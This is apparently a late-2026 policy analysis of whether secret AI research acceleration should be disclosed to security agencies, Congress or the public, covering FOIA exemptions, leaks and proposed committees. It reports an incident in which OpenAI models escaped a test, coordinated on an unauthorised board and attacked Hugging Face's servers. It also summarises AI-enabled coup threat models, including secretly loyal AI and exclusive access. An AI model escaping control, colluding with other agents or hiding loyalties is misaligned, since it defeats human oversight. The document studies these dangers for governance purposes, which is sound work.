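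It is less clear whether the agencies have the staff to understand a report of acceleration. In April, Mahmood said that CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees and had received $30 million in total since 2023, while two government documents alone had given it at least 21 tasks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The NSA has far more people, but it specialises in codes and hacking, not in judging what drives AI research.

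### Temporary secrecy

A more modest version of the view is that the security agencies should know first and others eventually. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker first and the public once it is fixed. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) would extend that practice to dangerous AI capabilities. Companies and others who discover such capabilities would report them to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public heard. The proposal would have Congress choose the coordinator, and it treats this reporting as a minimum that leaves other channels open. The secrecy is meant to protect the response to a danger, and it does not require keeping legislators uninformed.

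The White House seems to have reasoned similarly in September. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that the White House wanted to secure American systems before OpenAI and Anthropic shared new models with partners. In the encryption episode that VandeHei described, private warnings also came before a public one.

This version of the argument is persuasive when there is a specific problem to fix. It would justify weeks or months of silence about a model that could hack into hospitals, for example, or about acceleration at a company with poorly guarded model weights, until the company had improved its security. Acceleration in general has no fix to wait for, so secrecy about it would need some other limit, such as a fixed date or the release of the model responsible. Otherwise the officials keeping the secret would also decide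 when it was safe to disclose it.

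## The case for briefing the legislature in secret

Briefing legislators in closed session would give people outside the executive a say in how long AI acceleration stays secret. Supporters of this middle view argue that legislators make laws, approve spending and can investigate, so they need to know what the executive knows. Supporters also accept that rivals and foreign spies should not find out about the acceleration.

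Congress already uses closed sessions for sensitive questions about AI. In late 2026, several committees were examining whether the chipmaker Nvidia had complied with export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists a transcribed interview of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by three House committees, and Senator Andy Kim's call for sworn testimony and a classified briefing for the Senate. *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that senators had expected Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a public hearing on December 10, but he agreed to a closed-door interview with the Banking Committee. A closed session may persuade a reluctant witness to talk, but it also lets them avoid answering in public.

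### The senators' letter of August 2026

On August 4, the day the administration presented its unpublished testing framework to AI companies, five Democratic senators released a letter asking how the administration decided who could use which models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly addressed it to the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, the White House chief of staff, the director of the White House science office and the National Cyber Director. They did not address it to the director of the NSA, who decides which models the executive order covers.

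The senators mainly objected to June's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and the two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but they feared that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

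Their nine questions covered:

- the standards, legal powers and officials behind any restriction on a model's development, release or use;
- whether independent experts could take part in benchmarking;
- how a company could contest a restriction, and when officials would lift it;
- changes that officials had told developers to make to their models, formally or informally;
- how the administration would avoid disrupting legitimate users or helping Chinese competitors.

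None of the questions was about how fast AI research was moving. The one about informal changes to models comes closest to the secret regulation that VandeHei described in December.

The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The same format would suit a report on acceleration, with an analysis of research bottlenecks in the annex and as much as possible in the unclassified part. But a letter from members of the minority party cannot compel a reply, because the majority controls the committees and most of their subpoenas.

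According to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), Gillibrand led the group and, like Warner, sits on the Intelligence Committee. Yet both were asking which agencies evaluated models and under what authority. Either nobody had told them in secret, or they wanted an answer they could repeat in public.

### The argument from separated powers

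The letter includes a constitutional argument. The senators thought it essential that the executive keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures" when it uses authority Congress has delegated to it, as with export controls. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress can lend some of its authority to the executive by statute. If Congress cannot see how officials use that authority, it cannot sensibly decide whether to change or withdraw it.

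The senators' reasoning works well for export controls but less well for AI acceleration. An agency that merely receives a speed-up figure from a company is not using any power Congress delegated to it. The reasoning would apply only once the agency acted on the figure, for example by restricting a model.

A broader argument rests on Congress's power to legislate. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that this power includes the power to demand information, because a legislature cannot make good laws about conditions it knows nothing about. Congress could legislate on AI research whether or not an agency is involved, so it has its own claim to the facts and can take that claim directly to the companies.

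Defenders of presidential secrecy can cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court traced the president's control over classified information to the role of commander in chief. But the case concerned a Navy worker's security clearance and did not settle what a president may withhold from Congress. It also has little bearing on a figure in a company's own files that no official has classified.

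The constitutional argument supports telling legislators, but it does not establish how many should be told. If only eight leaders are told, they cannot pass a law by themselves, and colleagues who have not heard the evidence have to take their word for it.

### Fund, forbid or delay

Money is the simplest thing an informed committee could provide. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, a large increase over its earlier funding, and to let it advise senior officials directly. Legislators would have a much stronger reason to approve the increase if they knew that research at one company had doubled in speed than if they had only read predictions.

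Some members of Congress already want to measure AI acceleration. The bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. The bill responds to the July letter from AI company employees. Its co-leader, Representative Pat Harrigan, said it would give NIST, CAISI's parent body, the visibility it needs. NIST is part of the executive branch, so a law like this would inform Congress only if the results also went to legislators.

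Others are considering a ban. In a November 19 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper suggested that the next Senate majority leader consider banning recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was running for that post, replied with a plan that included a ban (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). To write one, legislators would have to decide how much AI involvement in research to allow. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a loosely worded law could prohibit everyday programming. A law that banned only full automation might not apply until most of the acceleration had happened. The figures that companies now keep to themselves would help legislators decide where to set the limit.

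Legislators who first learn of acceleration during a public alarm may also choose badly. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* argues for preparing early partly because a backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. An early private briefing would give a committee time to think.

Congress could delay secret AI acceleration more easily than it could ban it. A ban needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Either chamber can refuse to fund an agency's programme or a federal contract, because spending needs the approval of both. But companies would probably pay for most AI acceleration themselves, and refusing federal funds would not stop that work. To slow it, Congress would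 need to pass a new law or put enough pressure on the company to slow down voluntarily.

Congress can also investigate, and a committee that has been told about the acceleration in private knows which documents to ask for. When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will control both chambers and their subpoenas. At least one chair, that of the Senate committee overseeing homeland security, can demand documents and witnesses without the committee's agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026).

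### A joint select committee on AI

No committee is the obvious one to receive the information. The intelligence committees can handle secrets but specialise in spy agencies, while the commerce committees know the industry but seldom deal with classified material. Van Hollen thinks AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the potential threat from automated AI research is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. It proposes a joint select committee, set up for a particular task with members from both chambers, as the best chance of action. The measure creating the committee would determine who sat on it and whether it could issue subpoenas, receive classified material or send bills to the floor. Without subpoena power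 and access to classified material, the committee would depend on whatever companies and agencies chose to tell it.

Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator from Michigan, made a similar proposal on December 7. She called for a joint committee with full power to legislate and oversee the industry, "just as we did with nuclear energy in the 1940s". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five members from the same party from each chamber. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This is an encouraging precedent for sharing dangerous technical secrets with legislators. But the government owned the nuclear programme, whereas private companies own the leading AI models, so a modern version would have to place a duty on the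 companies as well as the agencies.

Other proposals differ mainly in who would take part. Van Hollen also wants a joint committee. Hickenlooper suggested a select committee of the Senate alone, and so did Senator Ben Ray Luján, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. A Senate committee would be quicker to set up because the House would not have to agree, but the House would remain uninformed unless the committee shared what it learned.

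Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a commission of congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts and AI developers that would make its first report within six months. It would consider, among other things, what information developers and the government should share. Such a commission might be good at designing a reporting system, but it would be poorly suited to receiving the reports, since no company would want to explain its research methods in front of its competitors. Six months is also a long time to wait if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before.

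Any committee would need staff who could question what it was told. Congress once had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants to rebuild that expertise, and Van Hollen would re-establish the office, independent of the executive. Expert staff matter more when briefings are secret, because a senator who doubts a company's speed-up figure can ask METR or a university professor in a public debate, but can consult only people with authorised access in a classified session.

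### Leaks and partisanship

Defenders of executive-only disclosure expect legislators to leak. One remedy would be to make members pass the same security checks as officials. After Representative Randy Cunningham's conviction for bribery, Representative Steve Buyer proposed this for the House committees that deal with intelligence and defence spending. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members* objected that Congress has no vetting service of its own, so the executive would gain the power to approve or reject the people who oversee it. A safer remedy is to leave research methods out of most briefings, so a leak would reveal little that rivals could copy.

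Legislators might also use the information for party advantage or to obstruct a president they oppose. Hickenlooper gave critics some evidence for this when he wrote that a select committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". White House officials could reasonably wonder whether such a committee would heed the warning in a confidential report or use the report to campaign against them.

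Supporters of a committee can point to cooperation between the parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Republican chairs joined the questioning over Nvidia even after Trump had pushed for Huang's reinstatement. Giving each party an equal number of seats would further reduce the danger of partisanship, though it could also deadlock the committee. Partisanship can also make oversight too weak, when a president's own party controls Congress and prefers not to ask questions. As for obstruction, the separation of powers is meant to let Congress delay the executive, and a president who dislikes a delay can argue against it.

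Briefing legislators might also lead companies to tell the agencies less. A company that volunteers information to the NSA may stop if it expects the information to reach senators who want to ban its research. This is a serious objection to adding legislators to a voluntary scheme. The usual answer is to make reporting compulsory.

### Knowledge that members cannot use

People who want public disclosure have the opposite complaint, that a secret briefing gives legislators very little power. Members who learn that AI research has doubled in speed cannot tell voters, and may be unable to tell colleagues whose votes they need. If they propose a law, they cannot explain why it is urgent. Senator Jay Rockefeller was in this position in 2003. After a secret briefing on NSA surveillance, he sent the vice president a handwritten letter of concern.

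Speaking out does not fully solve the problem. After Warner's remark about Mythos, the test results that could have settled whether he was right remained secret.

Supporters reply that members can question officials, put conditions on secret spending and press for declassification without going public. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings, although a member who revealed a secret there could lose access to future briefings. These tools work better for a full committee with staff than for eight leaders briefed alone. They also work better when the information comes straight from a company and no official has classified it.

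A secret briefing may even leave Congress worse off than no briefing, by making its members complicit. Suppose the NSA tells eight leaders that a company has doubled its research speed and that the government plans to keep this quiet. If they do nothing, officials can later say that Congress knew and did not object. The leaders would then have a reason to avoid an investigation, which would expose their own silence. If they had not been briefed, they could have criticised the secrecy freely once it came out. An executive that wanted political cover could gain from briefing a few legislators, especially after making its decision.

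Supporters can answer that keeping legislators uninformed would not protect the public either, because the company and the executive would carry on without anyone to object. Members who disagree can object in writing, ask for a committee vote or refuse a briefing whose terms are too restrictive. A written objection would at least show later investigators that somebody had dissented. But it would not warn anyone at the time, and an executive that controlled the document could keep the objection secret too.

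## The case for telling the public

Supporters of public disclosure want everyone to know that AI acceleration is happening and roughly how fast, but most would let companies keep their research methods secret. They object that a confidential briefing to an agency or a committee leaves out the people who will live with the results and many of the researchers who could spot mistakes.

Few of them have written about acceleration itself, and IFP is the main exception. In 2026 most were arguing about Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework for testing models, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to acceleration.

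### Consent

People cannot judge a policy they do not know exists. Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026. Anthropic made its last two statements to investors about its acceleration threshold the day before the vote and a week after it. The timing probably had more to do with the company's share sale than with the election, but voters still chose their legislators knowing very little of what Anthropic and METR knew.

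Some policies would fail if everyone knew the details. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) proposes reconciling such secrets with democracy by letting citizens approve the rules for keeping secrets without learning the secrets themselves. For example, citizens might agree that the police may use undercover officers without ever learning the officers' names.

A legislature could do the same for acceleration by openly passing a law under which companies report the pace of their research to an agency, keep their methods secret, and publish the figures after six months. Citizens could then debate the secrecy before it took effect. No such law exists. The executive order at least announced that the NSA would run classified tests of hacking ability, but it did not suggest that an agency might learn how fast a company's research was moving.

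A defender of secrecy could reply that voters left such decisions to the president when they elected him. This is reasonable for secrets that voters could foresee, such as military plans in wartime, but less convincing for a development that few of them had heard of when they voted.

Secrecy also affects decisions Congress has to make in public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for the framework's release, and its *Complaint* (2026) gives the example of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse the order created for software vulnerabilities. GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to lapse on September 30, and Congress was debating whether to extend it without having seen the terms on which companies took part.

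### Deep and shallow secrets

A secret is shallow if people know it exists but not what it contains, as when an agency admits to holding photographs but refuses to release them. It is deep if people don't know it exists. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) treats the difference as a matter of degree. A secret is deeper when fewer people know of it, they are of the same type, they know less, and they learn of it later. If the executive tells the other branches of government but not the public, the secret is somewhere in the middle.

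By mid-November 2026, outsiders could see from METR's redactions that evidence about Anthropic's acceleration was being withheld, so a journalist could ask for it and a committee could demand it. The encryption findings were much better hidden. Until December, hardly anyone outside the companies and a few agencies had reason to ask about them, or about the NSA's reported request to pause the research.

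Suppose a company that published nothing told the NSA that its research had tripled in speed. How deep that secret is depends on how one describes it. The public already knows that AI companies are trying to automate research, but it would have no particular reason to suspect that this company had tripled its pace, or that officials knew and had decided to do nothing. Pozen discusses a similar problem with the American government's radiation experiments on people during the Second World War, when the public expected secret military research but had no warning of experiments like these.

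Briefing the Gang of Eight would make the secret shallower, mainly by adding people from another branch and another party. Pozen points out that rival parties in Congress have an incentive to expose each other's misconduct, and that the executive branch has no such incentive. If the public heard about the tripling only after officials had settled their response, the secret would still have been deep while the officials were deciding.

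The simplest improvement would be to announce that the secret exists. A company could say that it reports its research pace to the NSA without giving the figure. This would pose very little security risk, and legislators would know what to ask for, but neither they nor the public would know whether the figure was alarming. The legal scholar Condon also warns that shallow secrets, which people know exist but whose contents are hidden, can conceal illegal conduct, so knowing that a secret exists is not always enough.

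### Checking the figures

Estimates of acceleration are easy to get wrong. Because METR published its full range of estimates, other researchers can argue about the assumptions behind them. An official who received a single confidential figure might never learn that other figures were about as plausible.

Public reports helped outsiders understand the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and on the same day the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy argues that safety researchers learn from this kind of quick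 disclosure. However, Hugging Face could have gone public about the attack, whereas people outside a company are unlikely to notice that its research has sped up.

Government tests need checking as well. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts the security reason for classifying the benchmark but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on Congress's behalf. Days after Trump signed the order, news broke that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute publishes some of its test results.

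Hickok compares the order with the rules for drug approval, vehicle testing and environmental permits. Agencies in those fields use some combination of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Drug approval is a useful model for AI acceleration because regulators publish evidence that a medicine works while protecting the manufacturer's trade secrets. Regulators could likewise publish evidence of a speed-up while protecting the methods behind it.

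### Rules that smaller companies cannot read

In a letter released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. The signatories conceded that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which regulators end up serving the firms they oversee.

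The largest companies had a head start. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the August 4 meeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed-source models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but a source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did not know whether they could submit their models. Being left out might spare these companies some trouble, or it might lead their customers to choose models that appear to have government approval.

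The competition argument is strong for disclosing rules but weaker for disclosing acceleration, because no agency is known to have limited the pace of research. If an agency secretly set a limit, a small company could break it unknowingly. For now, disclosure would mainly help smaller companies plan. A start-up building a product around today's models might change its plans if it knew that the models were improving twice as fast as before.

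### The limits of freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. It does not cover Congress or a company's own files, so nobody can use it to obtain a company's figure for how much AI is speeding up its research until an agency has a copy. Even then, the agency can invoke several exemptions to withhold it.

Protect Democracy requested the US AI evaluation framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. A White House official had reportedly said that the framework was unclassified but officials would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages of records. The AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed "very partly".

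On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's grounds:

- **Exemption 1** covers classified information. The government applied it to the seven-page framework and to messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.
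- **Exemption 3** covers information that another law protects. The government cited the 2015 cybersecurity law for the same records.
- **Exemption 4** covers confidential business information. The government used it for the partners' names, which it said came from companies' confidential customer lists.
- **Exemption 5** covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The government used it for the framework and for a draft of the executive order, the only record it listed on the framework's legal basis.

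The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. Either the official was wrong, or somebody classified at least part of the framework later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. Protect Democracy had waited 12 weeks for the letter, nearly three times as long as the government may keep a model for testing.

A report of acceleration would probably be even harder to obtain. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information can be confidential even if its release would not cause substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A speed-up figure volunteered under the framework could easily meet this standard, since Axios reported that the document was supposed to include confidentiality and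 nondisclosure terms. If the figure went to the NSA, a 1959 law would let the agency withhold almost anything about its activities.

Deep secrets are even harder to request because, as Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) observes, it is difficult to ask for information without knowing that it exists. Even if somebody guessed that there was a secret report of AI acceleration, an agency could sometimes keep its existence secret by refusing to confirm or deny that it had such a record.

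### Leaks

Somebody might leak the figure instead. The political scientist Rahul Sagar thinks some secrecy is unavoidable and leaks are a necessary but poor remedy for its abuse. Aftergood (2014) sets out the reasoning in a review of Sagar's book, *Secrets and Leaks*. The Constitution lets presidents keep secrets but does not explain how outsiders can tell whether they do so responsibly. Sagar thinks neither congressional oversight nor freedom-of-information law has been effective at exposing wrongdoing, so leaks are the remaining way to expose it.

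Sagar considers a leak justified if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety, and discloses as little as possible. He also thinks leakers should identify themselves unless they reveal gross wrongdoing. He calls leaks "bitter medicine" because the public can never be sure which ones to believe.

A leak about acceleration would often fail the first condition, because a company doesn't abuse public authority by doubling its research speed, and an official who keeps that secret may be acting properly. The leak could also mislead people. If someone leaked only the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in their own work, and left out METR's much lower estimate for the models, the number would be real but would badly exaggerate progress.

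Officials cannot count on preventing leaks either. Sagar (2013), in a reply to Pozen, attributes the government's failure to stop leaks to legal, technological and political constraints. News of a secret acceleration may therefore come out anyway, without the baseline or method needed to understand it.

Aftergood thinks Sagar gives up on official channels too early. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the executive branch fully overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. The cases that reached the panel may not have been typical, but they show that officials can correct excessive secrecy when someone is assigned to review it.

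### What companies could publish safely

IFP wants AI companies to publish much more about automated research. Its list includes:

- general measures of AI capability and of what drives progress;
- scores on research tasks, such as writing code and designing experiments;
- each company's own automation, including staffing, the tasks it delegates to AI, how often people review them, and the gap between internal and public models;
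- risk management practices and incidents;
- the documents that describe how models should behave.

In response to the worry about rivals, IFP argues that leading American and Chinese companies probably understand the general technical measures already, so publishing them would mainly inform everyone else. It thinks the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity, but would let companies withhold some recent breakthroughs.

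This argument is persuasive for a speed-up figure or the share of code that AI writes. It is less persuasive for some other details IFP wants, such as how each company divides its computing power between different kinds of training, because a competitor could learn from that division which methods were working. Companies could publish such details in a less revealing form.

CAISI could publish totals, such as the combined computing power that the leading companies devote to their own research. The US government has published the total of its national intelligence budget since 2007 while keeping most of the details secret. But totals and averages protect companies poorly when there are only a few. If two companies have an average speed-up of 1.7 and one knows its own is 1.4, it can work out that the other's is 2.0.

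A range is a better way to report the speed-up. Saying that progress was 1.5 to 3 times as fast as in a named baseline period would lose little information, because METR's main estimate was about that uncertain. Companies would have to use the same baseline and measure of capability so that readers could compare their ranges.

Delayed publication works best for technical details. A company could publish an internal model's scores when it releases the model, since anyone can then test it, and set a fixed deadline for models it never releases. Delaying disclosure of the speed-up itself would do more harm. Mahmood estimates that the United States leads China by seven months. If research had doubled in speed, a delay of that length would hide as much progress as 14 months had brought before, and the speed-up figure might come out too late to affect a decision.

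None of this fully resolves the fear of a race, since even a rough figure could lead a rival to speed up. Publication is more likely to help if several companies are prepared to slow down together, and more likely to do harm if they are determined to win.

IFP opposes a legal duty to publish the technical and company figures. It wants companies and industry bodies to make publishing them normal again, as it was in 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training. It also wants Congress to require openness about risk management, incidents and the intended behaviour of models, and to protect whistleblowers. Voluntary publication would avoid forcing companies to reveal valuable secrets. But the company whose research had sped up most might have the strongest reason to say nothing, and outsiders would not know whether its silence meant that nothing had changed.

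## Does a secret shared by a company and the executive concentrate power?

Executive-only disclosure would concentrate power in the company and the executive branch only if several things happened:

1. AI acceleration widens the gap between the company's internal models and the models everyone else can use.
2. The company tells the security agencies and nobody else.
3. Officials use what they have learned to get access to the better models.
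4. That access gives them an advantage in hacking, surveillance, political strategy or persuasion.
5. Legislators, courts, rival parties and voters do not object, because they do not know.

Acceleration leads almost directly to the widening gap, and the encryption episode suggests that companies may well tell the agencies first. It is much less certain that knowledge will lead to access. The ignorance of possible objectors is easy to underrate, because nobody sees the objections that were never made. The Center for AI Safety reported that in 2026 many members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of break-ins by the companies' models, which they could do because the break-ins were public.

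### What a late briefing misses

If AI progress runs at k times its old pace and the legislature learns of this d months late, it has missed progress that would have taken k × d months at the old pace. Legislators who assumed the old pace would think they had missed only d months of progress, so they are (k − 1) × d months further behind than they think.

| Speed-up (k) | Delay (d) | Old-pace progress missed | Missed beyond what legislators expect |
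|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 months | 15 months |

METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to the first row. The delay also leaves less time to respond. Suppose a committee believes a dangerous capability is 12 months away and hears of the speed-up after five months, when it expects to have seven left to act. If k is 2, the capability arrives after six months, so the committee has only one month left. If k is 4, the capability arrives after three months, two months before the briefing.

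These calculations assume that the legislature has no other source of information, that the pace stays constant during the delay, and that k measures all progress. The last assumption is easy to get wrong. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, uses a multiplier that covers only better algorithms. It attributes about half of normal progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power. If AI doubles the speed of only algorithmic progress, total progress runs at 1.5 times its old pace, and a five-month delay leaves legislators 2.5 months further behind than they expect.

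The pace is also unlikely to stay constant. If k rose steadily from 2 to 4 over the five months, it would average 3, and the legislature would miss 15 months of progress. Very high speeds cannot last, however. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a field that would reach its physical limits after five to ten more years of ordinary research. At 100 times the normal speed, it would reach them in about 18 to 37 days.

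The danger from a month of progress also varies. Ten months of progress might bring only cheaper and more reliable chatbots, or a model that can break into most government networks. The calculation shows how out of date legislators would be, but the harm depends on what the models learned to do in the meantime and who could use them.

### Exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is a detailed study of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. The three researchers are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. They identify three risk factors:

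- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey a single leader, whereas the people they replaced could have refused an illegal order.
- AI systems might have a secret loyalty, like a human spy, and build the same loyalty into the next generation of models.
- A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's.

Secret AI acceleration is most directly relevant to exclusive access. Davidson and his co-authors expect access to narrow in two ways. The number of leading AI projects may shrink because costs rise, the first company to automate its research pulls ahead, or a government merges projects for security. Within each project, fewer people may be able to use the best models, because companies will restrict dangerous capabilities and most human researchers will no longer need access once AI does the research. A chief executive could still demand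 unmonitored use, citing productivity, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security.

In an interview for AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that a company has exclusive access to its AI by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially in AI development to get it. A confidential report of acceleration would make that intervention easier, because officials would learn which company had something worth demanding.

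A head of state also starts with legal authority, public legitimacy and command of the armed forces. Davidson pointed out that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have been more vulnerable to executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. Davidson's clearest example was Venezuela. A leader who attempts this has to outmanoeuvre courts, legislators and rival parties, and he needs many people to carry out his orders. AI better than his opponents' would help him outmanoeuvre them, and obedient AI would reduce the number of people he needs.

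Officials with secret access to advanced AI could use superior hacking tools to read opponents' messages or disable military systems. Governments lack the staff to fully use their surveillance and law-enforcement powers, but cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. AI could also find loopholes in constitutional safeguards and write propaganda to help win elections.

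Forethought uses an invented scenario to illustrate how a head of state could use AI to take power, though it is not evidence that this would happen. He cites national security to put all advanced AI development under a new agency, and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with AI-designed campaigns. He monitors the population, takes selected opponents to court, and launches a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature.

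The Mythos tests suggest that hacking is the closest of these capabilities. In the 2025 interview, Davidson said recent studies had surprised him by placing AI near the most persuasive humans. In one, AI systems researched individual Reddit users and wrote arguments tailored to them. He expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, because it is hard to score a political plan automatically and train a model on the result. If he is right, early access would help officials with hacking well before it helped them plan how to outmaneuver a legislature.

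Davidson also doubted that exclusive access was enough for a coup, calling this route "a lot less clear" than one through a military whose AI systems obey the president. The obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on putting such systems in place. Without them, a plotter would need AI good enough to design powerful new weapons and build them in automated factories. Asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up". The estimate covers every route, including those that don't begin with a secret disclosure.

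Executive-only disclosure can concentrate power without a coup. An administration that knows research has doubled in speed can write its budget, plan military uses and negotiate with companies before the opposition learns of the speedup. It can also choose when to make the speedup public. This requires no superhuman strategist or illegal act, so it is more likely than anything in the Forethought scenarios, though much less harmful.

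### Telling nobody, the executive, or several branches

Stix and colleagues argue that a company using AI to improve AI without telling anyone could contribute to "unconstrained and undetected power accumulation" and disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly. The company might also release fewer models to stay competitive, so outsiders could see less of its progress as its lead grew.

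One recommendation is that companies share information about the capabilities, testing and safety measures of their internal systems with selected people, including cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The agencies could then detect a company's growing power. But if they told nobody else, the public and the legislature would be no better informed, and the agencies might gain power from the same systems.

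| Who knows | Who can restrain the company | Who can restrain the executive | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Its board and staff | Nobody needs to, since officials have gained nothing | Company leaders build up power unseen |
| The company and the executive | The executive | The company and dissenting officials | AI capabilities combine with coercive power |
| The company and several branches | The executive and the legislature | The legislature, and courts if a case reaches them | Leaks and theft |

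Telling the executive about an acceleration can be safer than telling nobody. Davidson sees few effective checks on the heads of AI companies, and an agency that knows about the acceleration can test the models, demand better security or restrict their use. In June 2026, a single export-control directive made Anthropic withdraw two models. A company's board and staff could hardly exert that much control, especially if AI had replaced many of the staff.

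A company acting alone also faces obstacles that a government does not. It has no army, so it would have to build one in secret or hide loyalties to itself in the AI systems it sells to the military. Davidson thought hidden loyalties would be risky, because someone might test a stored copy of the model years later with better methods and expose the plot. A president who wanted military AI to obey him could argue for it openly as commander in chief.

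Telling only the executive can be more dangerous than telling no one. The company has the models, while the executive has soldiers, prosecutors, spies and the power to classify information. Separately, neither has everything it would need to dominate its opponents. Once they share a secret, officials may ask for models without the usual safeguards, and Davidson thought companies could be in a weak position to refuse. American agencies have misused secret powers at home before, with far less capable tools.

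Which effect is larger depends on whether the company and the executive still have reasons to resist each other. If both expect to benefit from silence, they stop acting as checks on each other. An agency that hopes to use a company's best model may be slow to restrict it, and the company may hesitate to complain about how officials use the model if it needs the agency's approval.

Telling several branches of government helps because legislators, especially those from opposing parties, have more reason to resist the company and the executive. Forethought recommends that even information too sensitive to publish should reach the executive, a significant number of employees, expert bodies and legislators, "including multiple people from all major parties". Briefing only the president's allies would add little independence. The case for telling more people is strongest for facts such as the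 speed-up itself, since a leak would give rivals little to exploit.

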